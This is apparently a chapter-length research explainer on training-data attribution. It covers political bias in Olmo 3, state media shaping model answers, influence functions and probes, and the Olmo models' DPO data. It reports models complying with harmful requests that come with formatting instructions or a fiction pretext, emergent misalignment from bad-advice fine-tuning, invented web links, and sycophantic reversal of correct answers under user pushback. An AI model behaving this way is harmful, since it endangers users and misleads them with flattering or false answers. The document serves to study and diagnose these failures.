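Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in all six datasets. The samples are so large that random sampling error is small. The 95% interval for the Olmo 3 pretraining ratio is 1.73 to 1.82, but it doesn't account for the classifiers' mistakes, which matter much more.

On 2,923 news articles that people had labeled, the classifiers found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones. Correcting for these misses alone would raise the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents in the Olmo 3 pretraining data from 1.77 to about 2.25. False alarms could move it in either direction. About 94% of the documents in the pretraining sample count as neutral, so if the classifiers labeled just 1% of neutral documents as left-leaning, roughly a quarter of the left-leaning total would be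 errors. The classifiers' instructions may encourage such errors, because they list "estate tax" as a left-leaning term although it is the tax's official name in the United States.

Ceron and colleagues also compared left- and right-leaning outlets among the 94 most visited news outlets in the US. Of the Olmo 3 pretraining documents that came from these outlets, 85% were from left-leaning ones. But 74 of the 94 outlets lean left, so a corpus with the same number of articles from each outlet would get 79% of them from left-leaning outlets. The comparison also includes only documents that the classifiers had labeled as partisan, so it isn't a fully independent check.

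### The eight points behind a correlation of 0.88

To compare the data with the models, Ceron and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mini label whether each document supports or opposes eight policies, such as a larger welfare state or stricter limits on migration. The stance of a dataset on a policy is:

stance = (supporting documents − opposing documents) / (supporting documents + opposing documents)

In RefinedWeb, for example, 839 documents support stronger environmental protection and 217 oppose it, so the dataset's stance is (839 − 217)/(839 + 217), or 0.59. The researchers then correlated the eight stances in each dataset with those of the model trained on it.

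They report an average correlation of 0.88. This is the mean of seven correlations: the six in the table and one between the DPO data and the final Olmo 3 model. Each correlation rests on only eight points, one per policy. Falcon 2's own correlation also happens to be 0.88, and its uncertainty is easy to work out. The usual method converts r to a scale on which its error is roughly normal:

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)) = ½ ln(1.88/0.12) ≈ 1.376

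standard error = 1/√(n − 3) = 1/√5 ≈ 0.447

95% interval for z = 1.376 ± 1.96 × 0.447, or 0.499 to 2.252

Converted back to r, the interval runs from 0.46 to 0.98, so the true relationship could be moderate or almost perfect. For Pythia, which gave many invalid answers, the interval runs from −0.09 to 0.93. Averaging the seven correlations doesn't reduce this uncertainty much, because five of them involve versions of Olmo 3 and all seven use the same eight policies.

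The choice of policies also makes a high correlation easy to reach. Supporting the policy is the left-leaning position on four of them and the right-leaning position on the other four. Any left-leaning dataset will therefore tend to have four positive stances and four negative ones, and so will any left-leaning model. Suppose that both have stances averaging +0.5 on the first four policies and −0.5 on the others, with a standard deviation of 0.2 within each group. Even if the model's strongest opinions are on completely different policies from the dataset's, the expected correlation is:

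r = 0.5² / (0.5² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.86

A stricter test would reverse the signs for four of the policies, so that a positive number always means left-leaning, and recalculate the correlation. A high value would show that the model leans left most strongly where its training data do. There is slight evidence of this in the results, since both the data and the models have their weakest stance on law and order.

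The correlation also can't show which corpus a model learned from. The stances in RefinedWeb and the Pile correlate at 0.997. Falcon 2's stances correlate at 0.88 with those in RefinedWeb, so their correlation with those in the Pile must be between about 0.84 and 0.91, even though the Pile wasn't part of Falcon 2's training data.

### What else could produce the correlation

Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that their correlations don't establish causation. The data and the model could match because of a shared cause. For instance, people with similar politics may write both much of the English-language web and many of the fine-tuning examples. A chatbot that learned its stance entirely from those examples would still match the pretraining corpus. This can't be the whole explanation for Olmo 3, because the base model matches the corpus before any fine-tuning, although its midtraining data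 did include some instructions.

The classifier, GPT-5.4 mini, could also create some of the agreement, because it is a language model and may have political leanings of its own. If it tends to label ambiguous documents as supporting environmental protection, and the models under study lean the same way, the data will appear to match the models better than they do. GPT-5.4 mini reached an F1 score of 0.81, where 1 would mean no errors, against the labels that two people gave 200 documents. The two people often disagreed with each other, especially on spending cuts and public debt.

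There is also some evidence against a simple link between data and stance. The Pile has the highest left-to-right ratio among the pretraining corpora, but Pythia, which was trained on it, has the weakest left-leaning stances and slightly favors restricting migration. This result is unreliable because Pythia gave many invalid answers. It would be much more informative to change the balance of documents in one corpus, retrain the model and measure its stances, which Ceron and colleagues leave to future work.

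### Pretraining or fine-tuning?

Olmo 3's base model already leans the same way as the finished assistant on most of the policies, but more weakly. Ceron and colleagues conclude that pretraining establishes the match between data and model, because the correlation rises only from 0.91 after midtraining to 0.96 after SFT. However, with eight policies, the intervals for the two correlations overlap almost completely, so the comparison could miss a large effect of SFT.

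The fine-tuning data are also far more one-sided than the pretraining data. The SFT data have more than six left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, and they express a significantly stronger stance than the pretraining corpora on five of the eight policies. They contain far fewer political documents in total, but the model is trained on them last, and they are written as answers to users. Some of the imbalance may come from safety training. Common topics in the partisan SFT documents include stereotypes, respect and harmful requests, so a refusal to write a racist joke could count as left-leaning.

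Experiments show that fine-tuning can change a model's stance by itself. Bhatia and colleagues' models took different positions on immigration depending on the SFT dataset. Pretraining can't explain that difference, because the base models were the same. Ceron and colleagues also cite work that slightly shifted models' political leanings by training them on particular opinions.

These results are compatible, because pretraining may give a model its initial stance and fine-tuning may then strengthen, weaken or hide it. To find out which stage matters more for a given stance, researchers would have to vary each one while keeping the other fixed. The best example of varying the pretraining text comes from research on state media.

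### Chinese state media in training data

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, looked for government-written text in CulturaX, an open dataset of web pages. They compared its 189 million Chinese-language documents with 530,694 newspaper articles that followed scripts from China's central government, and 198,872 more from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Communist Party doctrine.

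To detect copying, the researchers counted the five-word sequences in each document and calculated the cosine similarity of the counts. If two articles each contain 400 different sequences and share 80 of them, the similarity is 80/400, or 0.2, which was the threshold for a match. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, matched. Up to 24% of documents that mentioned Chinese leaders or political institutions matched, while the rate for documents that mentioned soccer or the weather was close to the overall rate.

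Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news domain. Most of the state's text had spread to other websites, so searching only a list of official sources would miss it.

When the researchers counted copies of both texts on any website, the state text had 12 times as many matches as Chinese Wikipedia text. The 1.64% is about 41 times the share of documents from Chinese Wikipedia's own website, but that share leaves out copies of Wikipedia text on other sites.

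### Adding state media to a model's training

Waight and colleagues then tested whether such text can change a model's answers. They continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model that had seen very little Chinese text, on one of three sets of documents:

- news articles that followed government scripts
- other articles from state-controlled media on similar topics and from similar dates
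- ordinary Chinese web pages, without the state media

The researchers saved checkpoints as they trained on up to 64,000 documents, and gave each checkpoint the same fine-tuning in English. GPT-4o compared each model's answers to 144 questions about China with those of a model that had only the fine-tuning. After just 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favorable to the Chinese government than the comparison model's almost 80% of the time. The other two sets also made the answers more favorable, but by less. Asked whether China is an autocracy, the model trained on web pages and the model trained on no extra text both answered yes, while the model trained on scripted articles answered that China is a democracy.

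This is much stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the text and kept the fine-tuning the same. The second set of articles also makes it unlikely that the subject matter alone caused the difference. However, the 80% figure measures how often the answers became more favorable, not by how much.

The experiment also differs from how companies train their models. It trained Llama on the scripted articles in one concentrated block at the end of pretraining, when new text tends to have more influence. At the rate found in CulturaX, 6,400 documents with matching text would be spread across about 390,000 Chinese documents. Waight and colleagues describe the result as a plausible mechanism and say they don't know how closely the experiment resembles commercial training.

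### Looking for the same effect in commercial models

If state media influences commercial models, the models should be more favorable to the Chinese government when users write in Chinese. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in both languages, without knowing which was which. They rated the Chinese-language answer as more favorable 75% of the time for questions about China and 53% of the time for other questions, which is close to chance.

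Waight and colleagues extended the comparison to 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their official language. Answers in a country's own language tended to be more favorable to its government when the country had less press freedom. According to Good Authority, the pattern also appears with GPT-5.5.

Comparing two languages within one model is a good design because the weights and the developer stay the same. But something other than state media could cause the difference in answers. Ordinary people writing in Chinese may also be more positive about China than people writing in English, and developers may fine-tune or moderate a model differently in each language. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* notes that a model's region of origin affects its training data, languages and moderation rules together, so it's hard to separate their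 effects. Search results are another possible source. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) finds that when a system retrieves state media aimed at foreign audiences, its answers in different languages diverge more.

### What outsiders can learn about a closed corpus

Methods that count documents don't work on a closed corpus. Without a random sample, people outside the company can't calculate the ratio of left- to right-leaning text or the share that came from a government, and can only check sources they already suspect.

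Researchers can study the public web pages that the developer probably used. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* matches web crawls against a list of state-run outlets. These outlets supply up to 17.8% of the web data in some languages with little text online, with the highest share in Uyghur. A developer that trained on Uyghur web pages therefore probably included a good deal of state media text, unless it filtered it out. Lists of scraped domains, such as those the EU now requires, can support similar inferences. But they miss text copied onto other sites, and most of the state media text in CulturaX was copied this way.

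Researchers can also test what a model has memorized. Waight and colleagues gave commercial models the first ten words of 20-word phrases that are typical of Chinese state media. The models completed 3% to almost 10% of these phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from other Chinese web pages. The models had therefore probably seen the phrases in training, though not necessarily on a government website.

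Membership tests look for weaker signs that a model has seen a document. They rely on the fact that a model usually predicts text from its training data a little better than similar text it has never seen. A common measure is perplexity, which for a passage of L tokens is:

perplexity = exp(−(1/L) × Σ log p(token | preceding tokens))

If the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Lower values suggest that a passage may have been in the training data, but they can also mean that the passage is simple or full of clichés. The test therefore needs a comparison with similar documents that the model definitely hasn't seen.

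Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, divide each document into passages, combine several such measures and compare the result with scores from unseen documents. If a trade magazine's article scores higher than all but two of 99 unseen articles, for example, the p-value is (2 + 1)/(99 + 1), or 0.03. Their method answers three separate questions:

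- whether the model trained on a particular document
- whether a whole collection, such as all issues of the magazine, scores differently from unseen documents
- which documents in the collection are the likeliest to have been in the training data, while limiting the expected share of false accusations

The second question is often easier to answer than the first, because weak signs in many articles can add up.

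The test requires the probability the model assigns to each token of a supplied text, which a chat window doesn't provide. Fitting the combined measure also requires some documents already known to be in or out of the training data, and the developer may need to help identify them. Finding suitable unseen documents is also difficult. One dataset that Niu and colleagues use treats books from 2021 or earlier as likely training data and books from 2023 as unseen. Newer books may contain unfamiliar names and events, so a model could predict them less well even if it had never read the older ones. A magazine's publisher could avoid this problem by using unpublished articles that it commissioned at the same time as the published ones.

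## Tracing a behavior to individual fine-tuning examples

*Training data attribution* methods score each training example by estimating how much it contributed to a behavior. Fine-tuning datasets are more than a thousand times smaller than pretraining corpora, so scoring every example is practical when the developer publishes the dataset.

### What an attribution score estimates

The direct way to measure an example's contribution to a behavior is to remove the example, retrain the model and count how often the behavior occurs. Doing this for every example in a dataset of 378,000 would take 378,000 training runs. *Influence functions*, an idea from 1970s statistics, estimate the outcome of each run from a single trained model.

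Suppose the drinks-tax chatbot opposes the tax after its developer fine-tunes it on 1,000 examples. The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose a number that represents the behavior, such as the probability that the chatbot opposes the tax.
2. Calculate how much this number would change if each weight moved slightly. The list of these sensitivities is a *gradient*.
3. For each training example, calculate a second gradient, which gives the direction in which training on that example pushes the weights.
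4. Combine the two gradients into a score, allowing for how strongly the rest of the training data resists a push in that direction.

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, write the score of an example z as:

I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

- θ is the list of trained weights.
- f(θ) is the number that represents the behavior, and ∇f(θ) is its gradient. The ᵀ turns this gradient into a row, so that the whole product is a single number.
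- L(z, θ) is the loss on example z, which is high when the model predicts the example's text badly. ∇L(z, θ) is the gradient of that loss.
- H is the *Hessian*, a table that describes how steeply the average loss over all the training data curves when the weights move. H⁻¹ is its inverse. It gives more weight to a push that hardly affects the model's fit to the other examples.

Removing z from a dataset of N examples changes f by about −I(z)/N. In a model with one weight, the behavior's gradient might be 0.5, the example's gradient −2 and the Hessian 4. The score I(z) is then −0.5 × ¼ × (−2) = 0.25. With 1,000 examples, removing this one would lower the probability of opposing the tax by about 0.00025. Removing 200 such examples would lower it by about 0.05 if their effects add up.

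The influence function formula assumes that the change to the training data is small and that training has reached a unique set of best weights, which isn't true of neural networks. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that influence functions predict the results of real retraining poorly. They reinterpret the score as an estimate of how the model would change if its weights had to stay close to their current values. They tested the accuracy of their calculations against this quantity, not against retrained models.

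The scores are also oddly sensitive to word order. In models with up to 52 billion weights, a training passage had a significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. An article that begins "A burden on corner shops" and only then mentions the drinks tax might therefore get a low score, even though it is clearly relevant.

### Approximating the Hessian

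The Hessian of a model with 7 billion weights is too large to store or invert. It has 49 quintillion entries, which would take up about 98 million terabytes at two bytes each.

The usual solution is EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). It ignores interactions between layers and replaces the huge table for each layer with two small ones. One describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other describes how the gradients at its outputs vary together. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full table would have about 280 trillion entries, while the two small ones have 34 million in total. The small tables are easy to invert, and multiplying their inverses together gives the inverse of the approximated large table. The "eigenvalue correction" then adjusts how steep the approximation is in each of its main directions.

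Grosse and colleagues found EK-FAC about as accurate as an older iterative method and much faster. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) reports that EK-FAC best balanced accuracy and computation among several methods, though on a tiny model with about 1.6 million weights.

### Cheaper ways to rank examples

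Gradient similarity leaves out the Hessian altogether. It measures whether training on an example pushes the weights in a direction that strengthens the behavior:

score(z) = −∇f · ∇L(z) / (|∇f| × |∇L(z)|)

The score runs from −1 to 1. Calculating it still requires a gradient for every training example, which takes more computation than running the model on the text.

A *probe* uses activations instead of gradients. The investigator collects answers that show the behavior and answers that don't, runs both groups through the model, and finds a direction that separates their activations. The investigator then scores each training example by how far its activations point in that direction.

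An investigator can also give another language model a description of the behavior and ask it to rate each example. This method needs only the text of the examples, but the ratings are based on what an example looks like, which may differ from what a model learns from it.

### Why retraining has to decide

These methods all rank fine-tuning examples, so an investigator who asks which ones made the chatbot oppose the tax will get an answer even if the stance came entirely from pretraining. The top-ranked examples may also look convincing, because probes and judges select examples that resemble the behavior.

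To find out whether the top-ranked examples matter, the investigator has to train without them:

1. Remove the highest-scoring examples, for instance the top 10%.
2. Remove the same number of examples at random from another copy of the dataset.
3. Train a model on each copy, starting from the same checkpoint.
4. Measure the behavior in both models.
5. Repeat the training with different random seeds.

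The random removal is essential, since a smaller dataset can change a model's behavior whatever the investigator removes.

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) ran this test on *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning a model on bad advice about one subject makes it give harmful answers about others. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, then removed 20% of the examples, chosen in different ways.

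| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| Random 20% | About 45% |
| Most influential 20%, by EK-FAC | About 40% |
| Least influential 20%, by EK-FAC | Almost 55% |
| Least harmful 20%, by the safety classifier WildGuard | About 47% |

Someone who ran each condition once could easily have missed the drop from 45% to 40%. With one run of 440 answers per condition, the standard error of the difference would be about 3.3 points. The researchers trained 12 models per condition, which reduces it to about 1 point. Both figures are underestimates because they assume the answers are independent and leave out variation between runs.

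All 5,900 examples contained bad advice, so a label of "harmful" could not have predicted which ones influenced the model more. In another experiment, half of the advice was good. WildGuard separated the good from the bad almost perfectly, while EK-FAC made more mistakes. Removing examples by EK-FAC's ranking still changed the model's behavior at least as much as removing them with WildGuard. The most influential examples tended to be overconfident and clearly wrong, but these traits only partly explained their influence scores.

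The ranking also depends on the model. When Paulo and colleagues trained the same model with different seeds, the rankings correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlations were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for bad advice about cars, and some were negative for advice about careers and education. An investigator can't rank examples with Olmo 3 and assume that the same ones mattered for another company's model.

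For pretraining data, even one retraining run usually costs too much. In the study of social reasoning in Olmo 3 mentioned earlier, the researchers instead trained the finished model to forget chosen documents, which is cheaper. According to Ai2, when the model forgot the most influential documents in the corpus's literature category, its score on a test of social reasoning fell further than when it forgot random documents from the same category. This is useful evidence, but forgetting a document may damage a model in ways that never having read it would not.

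### Scoring examples against a concept

Influence functions often start from a single answer, so they can pick out training examples that share only incidental features with it. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, start from a concept instead. They represent the concept as a direction v in the model's activations and define the behavior as:

f(θ) = v · a(x, θ)

Here a(x, θ) is the model's activations for a test input x. The rest of the influence formula stays the same, but the score now estimates how much a training example strengthened the concept rather than its contribution to one particular wording.

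In one test, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on a mixture of normal and misaligned opinions and asked it about revenge. The model's answer recommended violence but also mentioned identity checks and freedom of speech. Ordinary influence functions linked this answer to training data about legal terms, tax relief and food. Concept Influence, using a direction for "evil", linked it to data about conspiracy theories, crime and historical oppression.

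Kowal and colleagues then ran retraining tests on four datasets, each half harmless and half misaligned. Their method outperformed ordinary influence functions on all four but takes just as long, about 1,170 seconds for 1,000 examples, not counting the time to approximate the Hessian.

A simple probe approximates Concept Influence. If we replace both the Hessian and a matrix that relates the test input to the training example with the identity matrix, the method does little more than compare activations with v. The probe took 57 seconds for the same 1,000 examples. It worked well when the training data resembled the test questions, but on a dataset of mathematical mistakes, which has no obvious connection to evil, it sometimes failed to find the harmful examples at all.

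Any of these methods can go wrong if v represents something other than the intended concept. Suppose an investigator builds a direction from answers for and against the drinks tax, and the answers against it all sound irritated. The direction may then mostly represent irritation, and many of the top-ranked examples will be irritated text about other subjects, such as complaints about late trains.

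### Mislabeled pairs in OLMo 2's preference data

The clearest success so far is *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), published by Goodfire, in which Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri traced a behavior of OLMo 2 7B to particular preference pairs. Nobody had planted the behavior. During DPO, the model learned to comply with some harmful requests, but only when they came with an instruction about format, such as a word limit. Without that instruction, it refused both before and after DPO.

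They first built a vector for the behavior from 150 prompts that the SFT checkpoint refused and the DPO checkpoint complied with. For each prompt, they ran both answers through the SFT checkpoint and averaged the activations over each answer. They then subtracted the refusal's average from the compliant answer's average, and used the mean of the 150 differences as the probe.

To check that the probe represented the right behavior, they added it to the SFT checkpoint's activations while the model answered. The model then began to comply with harmful requests, again mainly when a formatting instruction was present.

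Next, they built a vector for each of the 378,000 preference pairs by subtracting the rejected answer's activations from the chosen answer's. They scored each pair by the cosine similarity between its vector and the probe. In the highest-scoring pairs, the chosen answer complied with a questionable request and the rejected answer refused, while the reverse was true in the lowest-scoring pairs.

Finally, they changed the data and repeated DPO from the SFT checkpoint. They measured the behavior on 120 separate prompts from real conversations.

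| Change to the preference data | Reduction in the behavior |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the chosen and rejected answers in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove all pairs with an answer from four of the 20 source models | 84% |

The first two results show that the top-ranked pairs were a training cause of the behavior. Removing them had little effect on tests of mathematics and instruction following, so the model hadn't become worse at everything. Swapping the answers slightly lowered its mathematics score. More than a third of the behavior remained after the removal, so other pairs or some other source must also have contributed.

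The 84% isn't directly comparable with the other figures, because removing four source models deletes far more data. If the 20 models had contributed equally, about 37% of the pairs would contain an answer from at least one of the four, while the 30,000 top-ranked pairs make up 8% of the total. The researchers also tried four ways of choosing the models, each selecting a different set, and the 84% appears to be the best result.

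Scoring the whole dataset cost about $30 with the finished probe, about $320 with a gradient-based method, and $500 with GPT-5-mini as a judge. These prices don't include retraining. The probe gave the largest reduction when the researchers removed 30,000 pairs, but the other two methods did better when the researchers removed the fewest pairs.

The pairs may have been mislabeled because of how the answers were graded. The Olmo team had GPT-4o grade several models' answers to each prompt, then used the highest-scoring answer as the chosen one. If the grading gave credit for meeting a word limit, a short harmful answer could have scored higher than a refusal. In that case, both the preference pairs and the grading instructions caused the behavior, and a developer would need to fix the grading when preparing the next dataset.

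The scores show which examples pushed the model toward complying and which toward refusing, but they don't show why the first group had more effect. Xiao and Aranguri found a group of pairs that should have taught the model to refuse similar requests, yet it learned to comply.

### Predicting what a dataset will teach

Investigators normally start from a behavior and search for its source, but Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, published in June 2026, starts from the data. It looks for concepts that differ between chosen and rejected answers and uses them to predict which behaviors DPO will strengthen or weaken. According to the company, which sells a tool based on this work, the predictions account for about 90% of the variation in what the model learns.

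The team tested the method on Dolci, a set of about 260,000 preference pairs used to train Olmo 3. Training on Dolci made models more willing to comply with harmful requests presented as fiction. The team traced this to pairs whose chosen answers went along with the pretext. Changing the data or the training removed the problem and kept most of the improvement in general ability. The team also found enthusiasm for stories in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, a behavior no one would have thought to test for.

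Goodfire identified two other problems in the data but could only partly correct them. DPO led the model to give more web links on sensitive subjects, and almost all of them were invented. It also led the model to flatter users who asked nonsensical questions about physics.

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tested some behaviors whose source was certain. They altered 5% of the fine-tuning data to teach Llama 3.1 8B traits such as formality, overconfidence and a habit of mentioning goblins. They then tried four ways of preventing the model from learning each trait during direct preference optimization (DPO). Deleting the tokens that expressed the trait was less reliable for broad traits than for narrow ones. Changing the reward, the prompts or the activations during training worked more consistently.

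Ai2 (2026) credits these results to having published the individual pairs, the checkpoints and the training recipes. With open weights alone, an investigator has no examples to rank. Tracing is harder with RL because the model writes its own answers during training, so a list of prompts is only part of the data.

### Habits that survived the removal of their examples

Rosser and Lee (2026) expected to remove several ordinary habits from Olmo 3 by filtering its SFT data, and were surprised when most of them stayed. To keep retraining cheap, they used about 25,000 examples, or 1% of the dataset, and trained a small set of added weights on top of the midtrained 7-billion-weight model. They chose seven behaviors that became more common after this training:

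- using bold text and other formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
- referring to ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning liberal in political answers
- giving answers favorable to the Chinese government
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and suggesting something else

One study ranked the examples with EK-FAC, a probe, another activation method and a judge. It then retrained the model without the top 10% or 25% and compared it with a model retrained without the same number of random examples. Removing the top-ranked examples was generally no better than removing random ones, except when the behavior was refusal.

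Only about 0.2% of the examples, or roughly 50, contained a phrase like "your feelings are valid." Removing 2,500 examples chosen for their connection to the model's use of this phrase didn't make the model use it any less.

One other removal reduced its target behavior, but probably only because the training had failed to turn the model into an assistant. After the researchers removed the examples that a probe had linked to ethical frameworks, the model mentioned such frameworks less often, but it also scored like the midtrained model on all the other behaviors. Measuring only the target behavior would have made the removal look successful.

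### Could the methods have been at fault?

To check this, Rosser and Lee created a problem with a known answer. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations and trained a model that gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. They then used each method to choose 6,000 examples for removal.

| Method | Financial examples among the 6,000 removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
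|---|---|---|
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Activation method | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Judge | 5,837 | 0% |

The judge and the probe clearly work on this problem. EK-FAC beat random removal by only 1.8 points. With 800 answers per model, the standard error of that difference is about 1.7 points, so the advantage may be due to chance. EK-FAC did better in experiments by Paulo and colleagues, who calculated the behavior's gradient by contrasting aligned and misaligned answers to the same question.

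This control is easier than the real task because risky financial advice is a distinct kind of text, which a judge can recognize without knowing anything about how models learn. The control shows that the methods can find a concentrated and recognizable source, but not that they can find the source of a habit that thousands of unrelated examples each reinforce slightly.

### Training on code alone

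Another experiment gives better evidence that the search itself was misguided. Rosser and Lee fine-tuned the midtrained model only on coding problems, which contain hardly any politics or emotional support. Most of the habits appeared anyway, including the liberal lean and the tendency to present both sides. Bold text and validation of feelings were less common than after training on the full sample, and refusal didn't increase.

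Ceron and colleagues found more than six left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one in Olmo 3's SFT data, which makes those documents an obvious possible cause of a liberal lean. But if a model leans liberal after training on code, it didn't need the political examples to acquire that lean, though they may have strengthened it.

For refusal, by contrast, removing the top-ranked examples reduced the behavior, and adding the top-ranked quarter to the coding problems brought it back. If a behavior disappears when examples are removed and reappears when they are restored, that is strong evidence that those examples cause it.

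Rosser and Lee also edited the data by stripping the markers for bold text from the training examples, but the retrained model used bold just as often. This was their most surprising result, because bold text is easy to identify.

The test of bold text is also the most doubtful. A commenter on the post attempted a quick replication with Claude's help and found that removing bold from the right examples did reduce the model's use of it. The commenter understood the original test to have covered only the coding examples, although the post describes it more broadly. The original test found that the share of answers with bold rose from 29% before fine-tuning to 96% after it, but the commenter measured 69% before fine-tuning when using a chat template. The commenter used different questions and warned that the replication might contain subtle errors. If the 69% figure is right, most of the habit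 was there before fine-tuning, which supports Rosser and Lee's general explanation but undermines their test of bold text.

### What makes a behavior traceable

The compliance in OLMo 2 came largely from a minority of pairs that reinforced it, often because their labels were reversed. The rest of the dataset reinforced it much less, so removing those pairs greatly reduced compliance.

Most of the habits in Olmo 3 seem to come with acting as an assistant. Rosser and Lee think the midtrained model had already learned an assistant's character, and that almost any examples of helpful answers would bring it out. Olmo 3's midtraining data included an earlier instruction dataset from which the Olmo team later drew some of the SFT data. Rosser and Lee also tried starting the midtrained model's reasoning with "Okay," and, separately, counting only its usable assistant-like answers. These adjustments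 made it look more like the fine-tuned model, and for some habits they eliminated the difference. Differences remained for bold text, validation of feelings and refusal. Starting with "Okay," didn't make refusals more common.

They tested this explanation by starting from a checkpoint that had not gone through midtraining. Filtering then worked somewhat better for the two habits they tried, especially for validating feelings. This fits their explanation, but the improvement was modest, so midtraining is unlikely to be the only reason filtering failed.

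The behavior may also be spread across so many examples that removing a quarter of them leaves enough to teach it. Naseh and colleagues' model learned to censor most answers about Taiwan from 30 examples. If a dataset contained 300 such examples, removing 270 of them would still leave 30, enough to teach the behavior. Coding examples could also carry traces of a habit too faint for a reader to notice, much as *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes for agreement with users. The removal tests can't distinguish this explanation from the one about an existing character, because filtering would fail in either case.

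The experiment's small scale is another reason for caution. Rosser and Lee's fine-tuned model gave usable assistant-like answers only 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the published Olmo 3 model. Some of the habits they measured may therefore have increased just because the model answered more questions properly. Training on the full dataset might also teach preferences that 25,000 examples are too few to establish.

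An investigator can use the coding experiment as a quick first check. Before ranking examples, they can fine-tune the earlier checkpoint on data unrelated to the drinks tax and ask the model about the tax. If it opposes the tax in 75 of 100 answers, compared with 80 after the full fine-tuning, removing individual examples about the tax is unlikely to help. If it opposes the tax in only 35, the rest of the fine-tuning data probably contains examples worth finding.

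## Behaviors that no training example displays

Rosser and Lee's coding experiment suggests that a model can pick up a political lean from data with hardly any politics in it. Finding no examples of a behavior in a training set therefore doesn't rule out the data as its cause. In the best-documented case, Olmo 3 learned to abandon correct answers when users objected, although researchers found no example of this in its 260,000 preference pairs.

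### How Olmo 3 learned to give in

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* measures sycophancy with 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answers correctly. After each answer, the user pushes back with one of 11 messages, such as "Are you sure?" or "That's wrong! Try again." The sycophancy rate is the share of conversations in which the model switches to a wrong answer.

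For the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3, the rate was 12% after SFT, 32% after DPO and 33% after RL. Because the rate rose most during DPO, the researchers searched the DPO data for examples that could have taught the behavior.

A user needs more than one exchange to dispute an answer, and only 4% of the pairs contained more than one. Keyword searches and a model's review of the results left 11 pairs in which the user made a factual correction. Typically, the user asked for facts that an earlier response had missed, and the chosen and rejected answers both supplied them, differing only in quality.

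The model might still have learned a general tendency to agree with users from single exchanges. To check, the researchers had another language model score how strongly each answer endorsed the user's view. About 5.9% of the chosen answers and 6.4% of the rejected ones agreed with the user. When exactly one answer in a pair endorsed a false claim, it was the chosen answer only 10.6% of the time. Someone who read every pair carefully would probably have expected DPO to make the model less sycophantic.

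### What the model learned from the difference

The explanation is that the chosen answers in 125,000 of the pairs came from a far more sycophantic model than the rejected ones did. The Olmo team made these pairs by *delta learning*, in which a strong model writes every chosen answer and a weak model writes every rejected one. The model being trained is supposed to learn from the difference in quality. The strong model, Qwen3-32B, gives in on 13.6% of the test conversations, which is 22.5 times the rate of the weak model, Qwen3-0.6B, at 0.6% (the ratio uses unrounded rates).

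DPO implicitly gives each answer y a reward:

r(y) = β ln(π(y) / π₀(y))

Here π(y) is the probability that the model in training assigns to the answer, π₀(y) is the probability that it assigned before DPO, and β is a constant. If model C writes every chosen answer and model R every rejected one, the reward that best fits the labels is:

ln(p_C(y) / p_R(y))

Training therefore pushes the student toward whatever C is more likely than R to write, whether or not anyone wanted it to learn that difference. The formula doesn't prove that the student will also give in to objections, since the data contain no such conversations. The evidence for that comes from experiments, all of which start from the same SFT checkpoint.

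| Further training | Sycophancy rate |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5% |
| SFT on the chosen answers | 21.3% |
| DPO on pairs that GPT-4.1 selected from the answers of 23 models | 21.1% |
| DPO on the Qwen pairs | 38.1% |
| DPO on the Qwen pairs with the labels reversed | 0.6% |

The reversed labels are the strongest evidence because both runs used the same text and differed only in which answer counted as chosen. (The paper's main text gives 35% for the original labels, while its detailed results give 38.1%.) The student also picked up other traits of the weak model. With the labels reversed, it scored 39% on a general knowledge test, compared with 58% for the original labels, partly because many of its responses didn't reach an answer within the length limit.

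Imitating the chosen answers produced less than half the rise seen in the official DPO model. Six other training methods that contrast good and bad answers raised the rate to between 32% and 45%. The contrast with the weak model seems to matter more than anything in the chosen answers.

The result also depends on how users object. When they named a specific wrong answer, as in "No, the answer is B", Olmo 3 gave in about 97% of the time both before and after DPO. Even the model with reversed labels gave in 82% of the time. Someone who tested only this kind of objection would have concluded that DPO had no effect.

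### Predicting a student from its teachers

If the difference between the writers is the cause, it should also predict the results for other pairs of writers. The researchers used DPO to train 15 more students on answers by nine writers from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and OLMo 2 families. They compared each student's sycophancy rate with ln(s_C/s_R), the natural log of the ratio of the chosen writer's sycophancy rate to the rejected writer's. This log ratio accounted for 76% of the variation among the students (R² = 0.76).

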